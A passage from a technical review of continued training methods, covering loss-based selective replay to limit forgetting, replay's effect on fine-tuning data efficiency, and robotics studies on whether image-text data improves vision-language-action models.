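A fixed fraction gives the same amount of replay to knowledge that is disappearing and to knowledge that is safe. It also replays old data at the start of training, before the model has forgotten anything. Thede and colleagues designed Replay on Demand to avoid both problems. It gives each passage $x$ a score for its excess loss,

$$s(x) = \ell_\theta(x) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

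where $\ell_\theta$ is the current model's loss and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ is that of a reference model. For old text, the reference is the original model, so the score measures how much the current model has forgotten. For new text, the reference is a specialist trained on the target data alone, and the score measures how much there is left to learn.

At each step the method draws twice as many passages as the batch can hold, half of them old and half new. It ranks them together and trains on the half with the highest scores. Suppose the current model has a loss of 1.30 on a legal passage, where the specialist has 0.97, and its loss on a passage of computer code has risen from 0.40 to 0.50. The scores are the differences, 0.33 and 0.10, so the legal passage ranks higher. Once the loss on the legal passage has fallen to 1.02, its score is 0.05 and the code ranks higher.

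All old passages start with a score of zero, and training begins almost entirely with new text. The share of replay grows as the model learns the new text and forgets old text. Across the experiments, it reached 19 to 32 percent by the end of training, and on legal text it averaged 21 percent.

The model trained with Replay on Demand had the same legal loss as the run with 10 percent fixed replay, 0.967, but its general loss rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125, and its scores on general tests fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. However, Replay on Demand replayed twice as much old text as that run. Its advantage over 20 percent fixed replay was smaller. In that run, general loss rose by 0.082 and test scores fell by 5.5 points. Thede and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so chance could explain differences this small.

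A comparison at the same average share of replay gives better evidence that the method works as intended. Choosing the highest-scoring passages within a fixed replay quota helped with the target text but hardly reduced forgetting. Letting old and new passages compete for the same places helped with the target text and also reduced forgetting. During training on German, the method drew the kinds of web text most vulnerable to forgetting up to 2.1 times as often as expected from their share of the store, and drew stable kinds of text, such as mathematics textbooks, less often.

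Scoring a passage requires computing its loss, which by the usual estimate takes a third as much computation as a full training step on the same text. Scoring two passages for every one used in training therefore adds about two thirds to the computation. The developer also needs the specialist, which Thede and colleagues obtained from a complete training run without replay. Trying several fixed fractions instead also takes several runs.

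A smaller model can select the training batches for a larger one. Thede and colleagues recorded the batches chosen by a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters and trained a 35-billion-parameter model on them in the same order. The larger model roughly matched 32 percent fixed replay on both losses but did slightly worse on general tests, losing 5.0 points compared with 4.4.

Replay on Demand also depends on having suitable old data. Qwen's pre-training data are secret, so the researchers used Nvidia's as a substitute. After training on German, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores on general tests had fallen by 6.1 points with Replay on Demand and 5.2 with 17 percent fixed replay, even though Replay on Demand looked better when judged by loss on the substitute text. The gap was largest in reasoning and mathematics. Thede and colleagues point out that a model can lower its loss on substitute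 text by learning that text, which makes this loss a poorer measure of forgetting. Qwen3.5 also accepts images, but these experiments trained and tested it only on text. For multimodal developers without the original data, a fixed fraction remains the simpler choice, and it was no worse on these tests.

### When replay improves the target task

Replay can also improve performance on the new task itself, as Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. They trained text-only models with 150 million parameters on web pages, then on 4 million tokens of instructions, mathematics or computer code. When they added web pages to the final stage, they shortened pre-training by the same amount, so training always totalled 4 billion tokens and replay required no extra computation.

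They express the benefit as data efficiency. They trained models on different amounts of target data with a standard method and fitted a curve relating the amount of data to the loss on held-out target text. The curve shows how much data the standard method would need to match a given loss. A data efficiency of 2 means that the standard method, which uses no replay, would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss.

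Kotha and Liang tested replay in two settings. In fine-tuning, the final stage began with a fresh optimizer and its own learning-rate schedule, as it must for anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model. In mid-training, one schedule covered both stages, and the learning rate dropped sharply in the last tenth of training.

| Target data | Fine-tuning with replay | Mid-training with replay | Mid-training with replay and some target data earlier |
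|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (Flan) | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| Mathematics (FineMath) | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Computer code (StarCoder) | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Each figure is relative to the same setting without replay or early target data. (One of the paper's captions lists the gains of 1.87 and 2.06 under mathematics, but the text lists them under instructions.) The researchers tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for training without replay, so a badly tuned baseline does not explain the gains.

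Replay helped more when the model had not already trained on the target data. When all the code was in the final stage, choosing the right replay fraction was important, but once three quarters of the code had been moved into pre-training, replay no longer helped and sometimes made the target loss worse. Of the three subjects, however, code gained least from replay, even though it was the least familiar because the web collection excluded it. The model also tolerated less replay when learning code than when learning instructions. Rarity in pre-training is therefore a reason to try replay, but it does not predict the size of the benefit.

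Kotha and Liang offer two explanations. First, the loss jumps during the first steps on the new data, and replay may soften the jump or give the model more steps to recover from it. The second explanation is overfitting, which they illustrate with a linear regression in 400 dimensions. Fitting only a small, noisy set of new points gives worse predictions than a random guess, and adding old points to the fit reduces the error considerably.

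In the regression, a simple penalty on large weights worked even better than replay. But weight decay, the nearest equivalent for neural networks, barely improved the language models' loss, so it didn't remove the need for replay and its extra steps. Using larger models didn't remove that need either, since replay's benefit was about the same up to 1.9 billion parameters.

The researchers then fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, using substitute data for replay. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 to operate websites from recorded demonstrations. Its accuracy was 32.9 percent without replay and up to 4.5 points higher with general instructions mixed in. Those instructions helped more than demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset. The researchers also trained Llama on 200 million tokens of Basque, and replaying general web text raised its accuracy on a Basque test of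 common-sense reasoning by up to 2 points.

In these larger experiments, pre-training was already over and replay lengthened training by a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$. Kotha and Liang consider this acceptable because fine-tuning is usually limited by data rather than computation. That is less true of continued pre-training on billions of image-text pairs, where a replayed example may displace one the model has never seen.

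### Introducing target data earlier

Developers who control pre-training can add some of the target data at that stage instead of saving it all for the end. In Kotha and Liang's mid-training experiments, this more than doubled the benefit of replay for instructions and increased it substantially for mathematics, but did not increase it for code.

Replay during fine-tuning does not fully make up for introducing a subject late. In text-only experiments with one-billion-parameter models, models pre-trained on a mixture with a few percent of symbolic music had a lower loss on held-out music after fine-tuning than models trained on music only during fine-tuning, whether the latter used 0, 10 or 20 percent replay of general text. Early exposure also reduced forgetting, probably because the models began fine-tuning with a lower loss on music and needed smaller changes.

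The models trained on the 300-million-token music dataset many times during pre-training without overfitting badly, because it was mixed with general text. With only 3 million tokens, long pre-training runs repeated the data too often and the advantage disappeared. With 30 million tokens, adding the data near the end of pre-training worked better than including it from the start.

Someone who starts from a published model cannot change its pre-training, but the developer can publish a more useful starting point. Without replay, Kotha and Liang's mid-training was 2.8 times as data-efficient as ordinary fine-tuning for instructions, 6.4 times for mathematics and 9.9 times for code. They think this is because mid-training neither resets the optimizer nor raises the learning rate after it has fallen. They therefore ask developers to release the weights and optimizer state from before the final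 drop in the learning rate, along with the finished model.

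## Whether preserved general skills improve the new task

A developer who only needs a robot to put away dishes may not care whether its model can still read a chart, and would then keep image-text data in training only if it made the robot better at its job. Kotha and Liang found that replay can improve the target task in text-only models with small target datasets. The most direct multimodal tests come from robotics, where several groups have trained the same model with and without image-text data and counted how often the robot succeeded.

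The image-text data could improve performance on the robot task by preserving features that robot training would otherwise damage, or by teaching the backbone something new and useful. Only the first would be a reason to keep the original objective. If the second is the cause, developers should look for the most useful new data, whether or not it resembles the pre-training data.

### Robot training with and without image-text data

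The largest gain comes from VLAct, the robot backbone introduced in *Beyond Data Scaling*. Its developers kept the robot data, the training recipe and the total budget fixed, and varied only the other data in continued pre-training. Every batch contained both robot and non-robot samples, and the loss was

$$L = L_{\text{action}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{next}}.$$

They then removed the non-robot data, attached a new action head and fine-tuned the model on the target tasks. On LIBERO-Plus, the success rate was 75.0 percent after pre-training on robot data alone and 82.6 percent when the pre-training data also included detailed image captions. Adding 20,000 recordings made with a handheld gripper to the finished mixture raised the success rate by only another 1.1 points, although a model that already does well has less room to improve.

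Four other kinds of data each helped, but less than captions: examples of locating objects with boxes, examples of locating them with points, questions about spatial relations and viewpoints, and text-only chat instructions. A broad mixture reached 82.5 percent, almost the same as captions alone. The number of training steps was fixed, so the mixture contained fewer captions.

*Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a robot model built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. During fine-tuning, its developers added captions, questions about images, and exercises in locating objects to the robot data.

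| Benchmark | Robot data only (%) | With image-text data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa-GR1, kitchen tasks with a humanoid | 51.1 | 56.0 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, tasks with two arms | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| LIBERO and Simpler-WidowX | about equal | about equal |

The developers attribute the pattern to the first two benchmarks depending more on recognizing objects and understanding instructions. LIBERO leaves little room for improvement, since the finished Qwen-VLA succeeds 97.9 percent of the time. Limited room for improvement can't explain the result on Simpler-WidowX, where the model succeeds in only 73.7 percent of trials.

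The most extensive study, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, February 2026), shows more clearly when the data helps. It compared 89 robot models over 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 trials on real robots. The researchers started from PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it on 523 hours of recordings from a two-armed robot. The image-text data contained questions about where objects are and how they relate to one another.

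Adding image-text data improved success on tasks absent from the robot data, and under changed lighting, textures or cameras. It also made real robots better at following instructions. It made no statistically significant difference on familiar tasks in familiar conditions, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the benefit.

The original objective was harmless only in small amounts. In the standard mixture, one sample in ten was image-text data, and the next-token loss had a weight of 0.02. Raising either the share or the weight lowered success on familiar tasks, while setting them too low reduced the benefit on unfamiliar ones. The original objective therefore competes with the target task, and the best setting depends on how much the robot's work will differ from its training.

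Standard benchmarks may hide the benefit for the same reason. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* finds that models without any large-scale robot pre-training match or beat heavily pre-trained ones on LIBERO and the ordinary version of RoboTwin. The training and test examples come from the same environments, so a model can succeed by learning their patterns. Qwen-VLA's gain on RoboTwin shows that the benefit can still appear on such benchmarks.

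A 2025 ablation of π0.5 found a weaker effect. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that data from other robots and environments was important for π0.5's performance in unfamiliar homes. Web data helped mainly with objects missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant.

That doesn't show that web data had no effect on overall success, and it partly agrees with Lin, Arora and colleagues, who also found that web data helped especially with unfamiliar objects. The overall gain may depend on what else is in the mixture. π0.5 already learned from many robots and places, which may have left less for web data to add. VLAct's 7.6 points are harder to reconcile with this result, since LIBERO-Plus mostly changes the conditions of a task and does not specifically test unfamiliar objects.

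### Preserved features or new knowledge

The best evidence that preserving general skills helps with the new task comes from methods that add no data, because these methods could not have given the backbone new information about images. Freezing VLAct's image encoder and lower language layers improved its later performance on robot tasks, and adding a frozen copy of the original model improved TwinBrainVLA's.

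The captions helped VLAct even though only the upper language layers of its backbone were still training, so the captions' benefit must have come through those layers. It can't have come from protecting the image encoder, which was frozen.

*Beyond Data Scaling* treats the gain from text-only instructions as evidence that preserving general skills helps, because the instructions contain no images and have nothing to do with robots. The gain weakens the idea that all the benefit comes from new visual knowledge. But it could instead come from practice with varied instructions, which could make a model better at understanding a robot's instructions, or from reduced overfitting to the robot recordings, which any unrelated data might provide.

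The strong result with captions also has two possible explanations. The developers argue that detailed captions are close to the data the backbone was originally trained on, so training on them should change it less than training on other data. But captions also describe objects, their properties and their positions in more detail than most other image-text data, so they might equally be the best source of new knowledge.

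Lin and colleagues come closer to separating the two explanations by varying when the additional data is used in training. In one version, they trained the model first on image-text data and then on robot data alone. It did better than a model trained only on robot data, although nothing in the second phase preserved its image-text skills. Evidently, the backbone retained something it learned in the first phase, or that phase made it a better starting point for learning movements.

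The two-phase model also trained for twice as many steps, which could account for some of its advantage. However, mixing image-text data with robot data in a single phase also helped, even though it added no steps. That model saw 10% fewer robot samples than the model trained on robot data alone, so additional robot data can't explain its gain.

Keeping the image-text data in the second phase further improved performance on unseen tasks and instruction following, especially when instructions mentioned unfamiliar objects. The researchers suggest that continued exposure to this data prevented catastrophic forgetting. This is evidence for retention, but the model may have retained what it learned in the first phase as well as what PaliGemma 2 had already learned.

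Other kinds of data did not all behave the same way.

| Added data | Effect on the robot | Benefit from keeping it in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | Better generalisation | Yes |
| Descriptions of people's actions in videos | Better generalisation | Yes |
| Descriptions of the robot's own recordings | Better generalisation | None |
| Recordings from other robots | Better generalisation | Little or none |
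| The robot's movements as discrete tokens | No significant improvement | None |

Descriptions of the robot's own recordings did not help in the second phase, even though they are text and the model learned them with the next-token loss. Practice at producing text therefore does not seem to be enough to protect useful features. Lin and colleagues suggest that these descriptions did not help because they describe movements the robot model is already learning. Descriptions of human videos, by contrast, add objects and places that the robot data lacks.

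The discrete tokens test the effect of the loss formula more directly, because they also use next-token prediction but encode robot movement. With FAST, the compression scheme also tested for VLAct, they even lowered success on unseen tasks. Keeping the original loss without data resembling the original did not produce the benefit, which therefore depended on what the data contained.

A cleaner test would replay captions generated by the original backbone, as researchers have done with text-only models. These captions contain nothing the backbone had not already learned, so new knowledge could not explain an improvement. Comparing the results with those from captions written by people or a stronger model would then show how much new knowledge adds.

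Developers who want a working robot have little reason to separate the effect of preserving general skills from that of teaching new ones. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* describes a mixture of about 28 million samples meant to do both. Questions about charts, science problems and printed text mainly preserve general abilities, while object-location and spatial exercises also teach skills that robots need. The developers added new robot-specific material in which the model describes a scene, judges how far a task has progressed and names the next action. A gain from the whole mixture would not show which part caused it.

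### Whether image-language scores predict robot success

If preserved general skills caused the improvement, the models that did best on image-language tests should usually control robots best. Lin and colleagues tested this by taking the backbones out of their trained robot models and testing those backbones on standard questions about images. GQA covers objects and their relations, while SEED-Bench and MMBench are multiple-choice tests of perception and reasoning. Every kind of added data in this table had improved the robot's generalisation.

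| Training | GQA (%) | SEED-Bench (%) | MMBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 before robot training | 31.7 | 24 | 1 |
| Robot data only | 0.1 | 3 | 0 |
| With questions about images | 57.7 | 49 | 26 |
| With scripted descriptions of robot recordings | 0.0 | 6 | 0 |
| With AI-written descriptions of robot recordings | 0.1 | 4 | 0 |
| With AI-written descriptions of human videos | 0.0 | 9 | 7 |
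| With recordings from other robots | 0.0 | 1 | 0 |

Training on robot data alone destroyed the backbone's ability to answer questions, and adding questions about images raised all three scores well above their starting values. But the other four of the five kinds of data that helped the robot left the scores near zero. These four include the AI-written descriptions of robot recordings and of human videos, which Lin and colleagues rank with the questions about images as the most beneficial data for the robot. A backbone can therefore become much more useful to a robot without recovering its ability to answer questions.

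The scores partly measure whether a model answers in the expected form. PaliGemma 2 got 1 percent on MMBench, while a version tuned to follow instructions got 68 percent. Scores of 1 to 9 percent on SEED-Bench are far below what guessing would give. In these robot models, the part that generates movements uses the backbone's internal features directly, so it does not need a written answer. Those features may still have distinguished a cup from a plate after the model lost the ability to do so in its written answers.

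The researchers then added the data types one at a time and found cumulative gains in robot performance. They say the backbone's scores rose in parallel, but the individual results are less regular. MMBench rose from 26 to 60 percent when they added descriptions of robot recordings to the questions about images, fell to 33 percent when they added descriptions of human videos, and recovered to 56 percent with recordings from other robots. GQA stayed between 56 and 58 percent. The final model succeeded in 72.6 percent of trials on unseen simulated tasks and completed 69.4 percent of the work in real instruction-following tests. It did much better on both than the model trained on robot data alone.

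That model has both poor image-language scores and the weakest generalisation, so the two seem related. But it differs from the final model in several ways, including the amount of robot data, so comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of image-language skill. Lin and colleagues call for a more rigorous study of the relationship.

Earlier results also show that general skills and performance on the new task can vary independently. When Aissi and colleagues restored most of π0.5's ability to answer questions about images, its success on LIBERO tasks did not improve. In *Actions as Language*, two versions of a robot model kept similar general skills, but the one that wrote its movements as ordinary text did twice as well on a task that needed outside knowledge.

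General visual and language knowledge helps with some changes in conditions. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* compares two robot models on LIBERO-Plus, one fine-tuned directly from a vision-language model and one pre-trained at large scale on robot and image-text data before fine-tuning.

| What changed in the test | No robot pre-training (%) | Robot and image-text pre-training (%) |
|---|---|---|
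| Wording of the instruction | 88.1 | 85.6 |
| Lighting | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| Background | 95.5 | 97.7 |
| Camera position | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| Robot's starting position | 44.9 | 75.5 |

The vision-language model already coped well with new wording, lighting and backgrounds. It needed robot pre-training to cope with new camera positions and starting positions, which it would not have learned from captions. The pre-trained robot model did worse on reworded instructions, even though a tenth of its pre-training mixture was image-text data. The difference is small, but it is what we would expect if robot training had damaged some language ability.

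An average over all these conditions could therefore rise a lot even if the skills that the original objective protects don't improve. In this comparison, overall success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 78.3 to 89.0 percent, mostly because of gains under the robot-specific conditions. Testing separately on unfamiliar objects and new instructions is a better indication of whether general knowledge is helping.

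### Dropping image-text data in the last stage

Developers often keep the original objective during a long first stage and drop it when they fine-tune for particular tasks. VLAct drops the captions during fine-tuning. Qwen-RobotManip pre-trains on nine parts robot data to one part image-text data, then uses only the movement loss in standard fine-tuning.

VLAct's 7.6-point gain remained after this last stage, so the captions did not have to stay in training to be useful. In the experiments of Lin, Arora and colleagues, however, dropping the questions about images in the second phase reduced their benefit. That phase ran for 200,000 steps, which may have given the model more time to forget than a short round of fine-tuning would.

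The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* describes how fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can cause "VLA-to-VA degradation", in which the robot model learns to recognise a scene and perform the usual action there, and relies less on the instruction. A robot that has always opened the drawer when it saw a certain table may open it even when told to pick up the stapler. A benchmark with the same scenes and tasks as the training data would not reveal the problem.

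The report's remedy is to mix in pre-training data that resembles the target tasks and leave out unrelated data, which might dilute the new training. This replays only a selected part of the earlier data, which need not include captions or questions about images. The developers treat this as optional and use ordinary fine-tuning in their main experiments to keep the comparison with other models fair. Their default is therefore not evidence that dropping the earlier data works better.

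RoboTwin-IF tests whether a robot follows instructions by giving it different ones in the same or similar scenes. After fine-tuning on ordinary RoboTwin data, Qwen-RobotManip averaged 72.2 percent success, compared with 49.6 percent for π0.5 and 29.4 percent for StarVLA, which had no large-scale robot pre-training. Qwen-RobotManip could evidently still follow instructions after a final stage without the next-token loss. The comparison doesn't show that the image-text data in its pre-training was responsible, because the three models differ in many other ways and its robot data may also have taught it to follow instructions.

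*Qwen-VLA* keeps image-text data for longer. Its fine-tuning stage still includes questions about images, and weights the next-token loss at 0.1 and the movement loss at 1. It drops the original objective only in the final stage, which uses reinforcement learning to reward the robot for completing tasks in one simulator, SimplerEnv.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
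| SimplerEnv, familiar tasks | 70.8 | 73.7 |
| SimplerEnv, new kinds of task | 31.6 | 32.0 |
| DOMINO, moving objects | 25.7 | 26.6 |
| RoboCasa-GR1 | 56.0 | 56.7 |
| LIBERO | 97.8 | 97.9 |

Training in a single simulator without image-text data did not reduce success in any of these tests, including those with new tasks and moving objects. The improvements outside familiar SimplerEnv tasks are all below one point, so they are weak evidence that the skills transferred. The lack of any decline agrees with the earlier finding that reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting than supervised training. But the training also used a low learning rate, $5\times10^{-6}$, and Qwen-VLA's developers did not compare it with a version that kept the image-text loss.
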